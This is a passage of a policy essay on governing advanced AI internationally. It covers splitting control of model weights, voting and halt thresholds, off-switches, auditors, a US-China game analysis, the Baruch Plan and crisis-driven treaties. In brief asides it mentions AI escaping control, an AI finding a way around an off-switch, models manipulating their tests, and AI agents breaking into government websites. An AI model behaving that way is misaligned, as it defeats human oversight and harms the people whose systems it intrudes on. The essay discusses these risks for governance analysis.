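Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, hopes to reduce this intrusion. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes an AI auditor that examines data on the data owner's computer, answers one permitted question and deletes itself. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, worries that a would-be dictator could find a way around the privacy protection. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might use such a tool to justify collecting more data, but notes that they already collect a great deal.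 The auditor would limit what inspectors see, but somebody would still have to stop the authority from using it to identify critics.

### Dividing control of the weights and chips

MacAskill's nine founding countries could use a method called Shamir's secret sharing to divide control of the encrypted weights. The secret would be the key to the weights. In the simplest case, it is a number that marks where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country receives one point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and read the number, but one country alone learns nothing, because a line through its point could cross the axis anywhere. MacAskill proposes requiring six of the nine founders, so engineers would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

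With this secret-sharing system, four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to take part. But it protects a stored model much better than one in daily use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them then.

Splitting ownership of the chips would help with a model already in use. Forethought mentions a variant in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy its share at any time. New Zealand could then withdraw its contribution without shutting down the whole project. But if the United States kept half the chips, it could continue alone. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, better methods would make up for the lost half in about five months.

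### Voting rules and expiry dates

A supermajority makes it hard for a central body to start something reckless, but just as hard to stop or repair something it is already doing. A safer rule would require broad agreement to proceed and much less to halt. The right number depends on how often members would halt the system for bad reasons and how reliably they would recognise a real danger. As an illustration, suppose each of nine founders has a 5% chance a year of wanting an unjustified halt and a 60% chance of recognising a real danger, all independently:

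| Founders needed to halt | Chance of an unjustified halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 97% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 48% |

On these assumptions, a third of the members is a much better threshold than one member or two-thirds. Poland's old parliament shows the danger of a one-member threshold. Any deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions, and in the eighteenth century foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

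Votes also have to remain fair after AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar would give each country a fixed share of the votes, because if each person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps including digital ones. They acknowledge that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

An expiry date gives members a chance to correct such mistakes. MacAskill would replace his project's interim rules within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. He borrows the idea from Intelsat, which replaced its 1964 interim rules in 1973 with permanent ones that reduced American voting power. But satellites did not give the United States control over the countries it was negotiating with. Five years after AGI, the state with the most control over the project might be able to dictate the new terms, so members would do better to review the rules before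 AGI too. They should also agree beforehand what happens if negotiations fail, because an authority that continues by default has little reason to negotiate.

### Auditors and safe ways to object

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for an American government project, but an international body could use most of them. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block training a new model or expanding what a model may do. The people who measure risks would work separately from those who manage them. Staff could object through a channel that has to resolve the dispute, and could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. Both leaders and technical staff could order an emergency pause, and the project would have a plan in case insiders tried to seize power.

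Warnings would also have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system that began relaying urgent intelligence in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

These safeguards could catch many mistakes and some misconduct, but they are weak against a government that appoints the board and commands the police. Outside auditors are more independent, but Kokotajlo warns that governments or companies might corrupt them, and that experts could disguise dangerous work as safety research. If auditors came once a month, a laboratory could also break the rules between visits.

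He would publish the research logs of frontier data centres as they are produced, but keep customers' conversations private. Competitors would then have the knowledge and the motive to find faults. Publication would also help others copy the research, which Plan A accepts because it aims to let other companies and countries catch up. A central monopoly would find this safeguard harder to use because it would have eliminated the competitors best able to criticise it.

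### Several states with an off-switch

Multi-sovereign deterrence adapts the sabotage threat described by Hendrycks and colleagues so that it restrains the central body as well as rival states. There would be three ways to halt dangerous work:

- The central body could cut off a member's access to models and then to chips.
- A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off data centres without the body's consent.
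- As a last resort, a state could attack a data centre.

The second method is the most valuable, because small states could take part and it would work even if someone had captured the central body. Only a few states could use the third, and it might start a war. An off-switch could also fail if its manufacturer had left a secret way around it, or if a very capable AI found one.

It would still be unclear what should trigger action, as it is for sabotage. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Hendrycks has since given an example of a trigger, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. But a laboratory could automate most of its research, keep a few people in charge, and say it had not crossed that line.

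Plan A uses off-switches without a central regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the United States and China could each disable the data centres the other built after the agreement. Kokotajlo's reason for the off-switches is that chips would accumulate during a slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, a race that would once have taken a year might take a month. Destroying the new chips would return both sides to roughly where they started.

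Rodriguez raises an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups. If the United States destroyed China's chips to punish cheating, China would destroy America's in return, so the United States might tolerate the cheating to save its own economy. Kokotajlo replies that the damage is meant to be severe so that governments don't use the switches in a trade dispute. They would respond to lesser threats with tariffs and other diplomatic pressure. The threat to use the switches is therefore probably credible against an obvious attempt at domination, but much less credible against a series of small violations.

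### One central regime or several overlapping ones

Governments could also avoid a single authority by dividing its work among several bodies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare the two approaches using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements:

| Issue | One central body | Several overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|
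| Authority | Can apply consistent rules | May contradict one another |
| Cost of taking part | Lower, with fewer meetings and less duplication | Higher, especially for poor states and charities |
| Speed | Slow to create and often slow to change | Small groups can act sooner |
| Failure | Affects everything the body does | Other bodies may keep working |
| Breadth and depth | Strict rules discourage members | States can join only the parts they accept |
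| Forum shopping | Little opportunity | States can choose the body that suits them |

Large negotiations can take years. It took 19 countries eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. More ambitious rules can also keep countries from joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval.

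Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to switch from chemicals that damaged the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. States took almost three decades to agree to reduce those too. Similarly, one AI body might tell companies to publish their safety methods while another tells them to keep those methods secret.

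Forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or harm. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. But rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN body where poorer countries were pressing their case, and eventually into the World Trade Organization. Dividing authority also doesn't necessarily prevent capture by industry. A company can concentrate its lobbying on one central body, but with ten bodies, it may be the only participant that can afford to attend every meeting.

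Cihon and colleagues treat the World Trade Organization as their main example of successful centralisation. Yet its appeals court is paralysed, which shows that a central body has authority only as long as its most powerful members let it work. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they recommend watching whether the existing bodies learn to coordinate before replacing them.

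### If the threshold is real

If AI passes a point beyond which one project could cause irreversible harm within months, the warning about lasting design errors becomes more important, since there may be no later chance to correct them. The objection about speed also becomes stronger. A 91-month negotiation would be too slow once the danger had appeared, so states would need to create the institution beforehand or begin with a small group.

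The case for letting countries experiment with different rules is weaker when the first serious mistake could kill everyone, because nobody could learn from it as they can from mistakes in regulating AI tutors or self-driving cars. Forum shopping also becomes much more dangerous, because a developer needs only one lenient jurisdiction. There is therefore a good case for common limits on the few activities that could cause such harm, while several bodies could continue to deal with everything else.

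Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that a central body could cover only a few closely related issues, such as the most dangerous uses of AI or the hardware behind them. The body also wouldn't need to own the best models to enforce common limits. An inspectorate without them would be much less likely than MacAskill's project to become a world government, and governments could replace it more easily if it failed. If governments did create a single project, they should test its off-switches and voting rules while its models were still too weak to get around them.

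## Would the major powers agree?

Shared limits would achieve little without the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models. Each country would probably accept limits only if it expected the other to keep them.

### A game between two states

Imagine that two rival states must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. These invented numbers show how much a state values each outcome:

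| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains its developers. Restraint is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so restraint is worth more only if p is greater than one half. This is an assurance problem, because both states like mutual restraint best, but if each thinks the other will probably race, both will race and get 1 instead of 4.

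Suppose instead that racing a restrained rival is worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser. Racing is now worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always 1 more than restraint. The two states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even if it is certain the other will keep its promise.

Verification can change this. Suppose a restrained state has some chance of catching a rival that races, and can then start racing soon enough that both get 1. Cheating becomes less attractive, and being cheated becomes less disastrous. Even if undetected cheating is still worth 5, restraint can now pay:

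| Chance of catching a racing rival | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraint is above |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | Never pays |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% |

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation. But the table applies only if the honest state can still catch up when inspectors discover the cheating, which it can't if the other state already has a decisive lead.

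Shared fear of AI also helps. Suppose both governments believe that any race has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone, including the winner. The value of racing against a restrained rival then falls from 5 to 3, and restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 38% likely to show restraint too, even without verification. But both governments must share the fear. If one puts the risk at only 5%, racing against a restrained rival is still worth 4.75 to it. The other government would expect it to race, and so would race too, however much it feared a disaster.

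Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. If a state in the first game thought that holding back while its rival raced would lead to permanent subjugation, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, it would have to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. Politicians who describe AI as a contest for world dominance therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they also worry about losing control.

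### The United States

The head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2025. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles from two years earlier, so neither position seems permanent.

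*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) explains the American position this way: the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so it has little reason to constrain them through a treaty. This is true of American companies, but a treaty could also restrain Chinese companies, which no American law can do.

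The administration's main safety measure so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are supposed to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, hire an external auditor, and have a board committee review the findings.

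Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

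The commitment may make American laboratories safer, but it does little to reassure China, because Chinese officials will not see the reports either. In the game, restraint does not raise a rival's estimate of p unless the rival can observe it. The auditors could still be useful to a later treaty, since they would already know the laboratories.

The administration is willing to restrict AI and sign agreements about it. In June it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models with a single letter. In November it joined eight partners in a pact to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). It seems to object to letting an international body, or a rival, share in decisions about American AI.

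### China

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He emphasised sharing AI with developing countries and warned against letting a few countries and companies keep it for themselves. This appeals to the many governments that have no frontier laboratory and few chips. The proposal offers access to AI, but it would not limit how capable a model a Chinese company could build.

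China also gives up little by supporting multilateral oversight while the United States refuses to take part. A serious test of that support would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Tests run inside a secured computer might eventually overcome this objection.

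Talks between the US and China have produced modest results. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the most significant as a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The promise was fairly easy to make, since neither government had much reason to want such a system, and it is almost impossible to verify. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, though Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart.

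### The UN Secretary-General's request

On 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year and suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable in the same way as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

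These are sensible first steps, and none of them requires a definition of AGI. But a "framework" can be anything from a treaty to a non-binding statement of intentions, and Guterres cannot make states agree to a treaty. The UN usually seeks consensus on such texts, which Wilkinson and colleagues warn can reduce them to the lowest common denominator. If the United States and China both have to accept the wording, the framework due by November 2027 will probably require very little change from either.

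The final declaration of the Barbados summit urged governments and investors to build AI capacity in poorer countries. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A framework that offered poorer countries only restrictions would have trouble winning their support.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration remained open for signature, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Both documents list companies too, including Anthropic,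 Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Developers promise to create mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than most existing rules and would cover the unreleased model that first raised the question. The signatories also promise common evaluation methods, a public collection of testing tools, and safe channels for whistleblowers.

Much of the rest is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will merely explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The official texts also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include it among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

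*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there are also no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, so the administration was at least willing to listen. For now, two of the leading American laboratories have made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not made.

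Britain might have a better chance of bringing in the missing states. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against loss of control, but needs support from the United States and China. Both are G20 members, so Britain would at least not have to persuade them to join a new forum.

### What excluded states might do

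If the United States and China made a deal on their own, other governments could accept it and ask for access to the best models. They could also rely on open-weight models, side with one of the two powers, or try to build frontier AI themselves.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends the last option to "bridge powers", countries with talented researchers and some computing power, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Otherwise, the paper argues, these countries must either depend on foreign models or risk falling behind economically and militarily. A hospital system that runs on an American model, for example, is vulnerable if Washington cuts off access.

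The partnership would have a few central facilities and would pool its members' chips, data and researchers. Members could contribute money, equipment or staff and receive rights to use the models in return. The partnership would try new methods rather than copy the American companies on a smaller budget. It would specialise in reliable AI, for which Abecassis and colleagues see an unmet demand.

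Their figures show how hard this would be. In October 2025, the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They also projected that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, roughly what the European Union had already committed to AI infrastructure.

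The plan looks more feasible now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models have turned out to use fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for one chip, 79,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about five weeks. But a laboratory needs far more chips for experiments than for its final training run. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies, so the US government could obstruct the project.

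Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many are available to those countries, because it counts people who left long ago and may want to stay in California.

Another frontier project would make global restraint harder. In the first version of the game, a state should restrain itself if its one rival is 70% likely to do so. With two such rivals deciding independently, the chance that both show restraint falls to 49%. If one racing state is enough to spoil the agreement, racing becomes slightly more attractive.

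However, the partnership would give its members bargaining power, because they could offer not to build above a limit in return for guaranteed access. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate. The United States and China would probably find it easier to offer them access and a vote now than to negotiate with them after they have built a frontier laboratory.

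### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for offering to share control of a decisive technology is the Baruch Plan, which the American representative Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The plan proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and could inspect any country. No state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

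The Soviet Union replied within a week that the order should be reversed, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons first and settling the details of control afterwards. It also wanted to keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

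The order mattered because each side would have been vulnerable during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its scientists would have known how to make them and Soviet scientists would not. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Stalin also badly wanted a bomb, and probably no version of the plan would have satisfied him.

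An AI treaty would face the same problem. If states froze development today, whoever was ahead would stay ahead, and inspections would show each side what the other could do. A treaty could reduce this problem by having both sides give up something at each stage. For example, each could open one data centre to inspectors in the first month, and ten more only after the other had done the same.

But the comparison fails in several ways, and not all of them are encouraging:

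- In 1946 the leading power offered to share control. In 2026 the leading power rejects central control, so nobody has made China an offer comparable to Baruch's.
- The United States had a monopoly on the bomb. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best public American ones, so a freeze would leave China much less far behind than the Soviet Union was.
- Governments owned the bombs and could give them up without closing a profitable business. Private companies own most frontier models, and millions of customers depend on them.
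- A bomb in storage does not act on its own. AI might escape from the state that built it, so the two powers have a reason to fear the technology itself as well as each other.

The last difference is the best reason to think an AI agreement could succeed where the Baruch Plan failed. But it only helps if both governments believe in the danger, and a government that believes it can control its own AI has much the same reason to race as Stalin had.

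### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, think rapid progress toward agreement may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, an autonomous weapon that starts a conflict, or a system that escapes control. They don't want a crisis, but argue that governments should prepare to use one, because a shock can briefly weaken the people who normally block agreements.

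After banks failed in many countries in 2007 and 2008, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold. Central banks and finance ministries already existed, the harm hit all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood its cause. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but the attack led to few new international rules, because no international body was responsible for handling such attacks. The COVID-19 pandemic did far more harm, causing at least 19 million excess deaths by one estimate. Yet governments mostly acted separately, even though the World Health Organization existed to coordinate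 them.

The pandemic is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough disaster will bring states together. It hit every major power, but the United States and China spent much of it blaming each other. An AI disaster could easily divide them too. If criminals shut down American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model, Congress would be more likely to demand sanctions than a joint inspectorate. A disaster could also show how powerful AI had become, which would make winning the AI race look more valuable.

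The breach of Hugging Face was a small test of the theory. Within four months, it had helped produce the Call for Control, the White House commitment and the Paris Call, but the United States and China had not agreed on shared limits. This suggests that a warning shot produces declarations more readily than binding rules. Since nobody was hurt, it doesn't show that a larger crisis would also fail to produce shared limits.

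Preparation would still help. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency, building the means to shut models down, and setting up private channels between governments. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of accidents that September, partly because they could negotiate it at the IAEA. But relying on a crisis is risky because nobody can choose its size, and it may be too small to change anything or so large that there is no chance to learn from it.

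### A pact that needs no trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a narrower agreement that would not have to wait for a disaster. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, expects the two powers to keep disagreeing about censorship, surveillance and military AI. But neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

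The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards were improving, both would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The chance of being caught cheating, and the consequences, must be great enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

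This fits the game well, because a moderate chance of detection can be enough. It also has a precedent. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most of these tests from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections for them.

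Unfortunately, several of Wagman's warning signs would appear inside a laboratory, so, like underground nuclear tests, they would be hard for outsiders to detect. Reporting a model's attempts to manipulate its tests might also trigger a pause, which a laboratory could avoid by keeping quiet.

The pause would also come when states were most tempted to break it. The signs would appear just as a laboratory was about to gain a valuable ability, when winning might look worth 5 instead of 3. Governments could reduce the temptation by starting with short, early pauses. Suppose they divided the second game into ten equal stages and checked each other after every one. A state that cheated in the first stage would gain 0.1, but if its rival raced from then on, it would lose 0.3 in each of the other nine, or 2.7 in total. This works only if no single stage gives a cheating state a decisive lead, and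 if neither side knows which stage will be the last.

A narrow pact is more promising than waiting for a crisis, and it would also help if a crisis came. The best starting point is events that outsiders can detect. Görgen notes that OpenAI did not detect its agents getting into the websites of two US government agencies, and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. The United States and China could promise to tell each other within a day of learning that an AI agent had broken into a system abroad. Victims and independent researchers could then expose some of the incidents that either side tried to hide.
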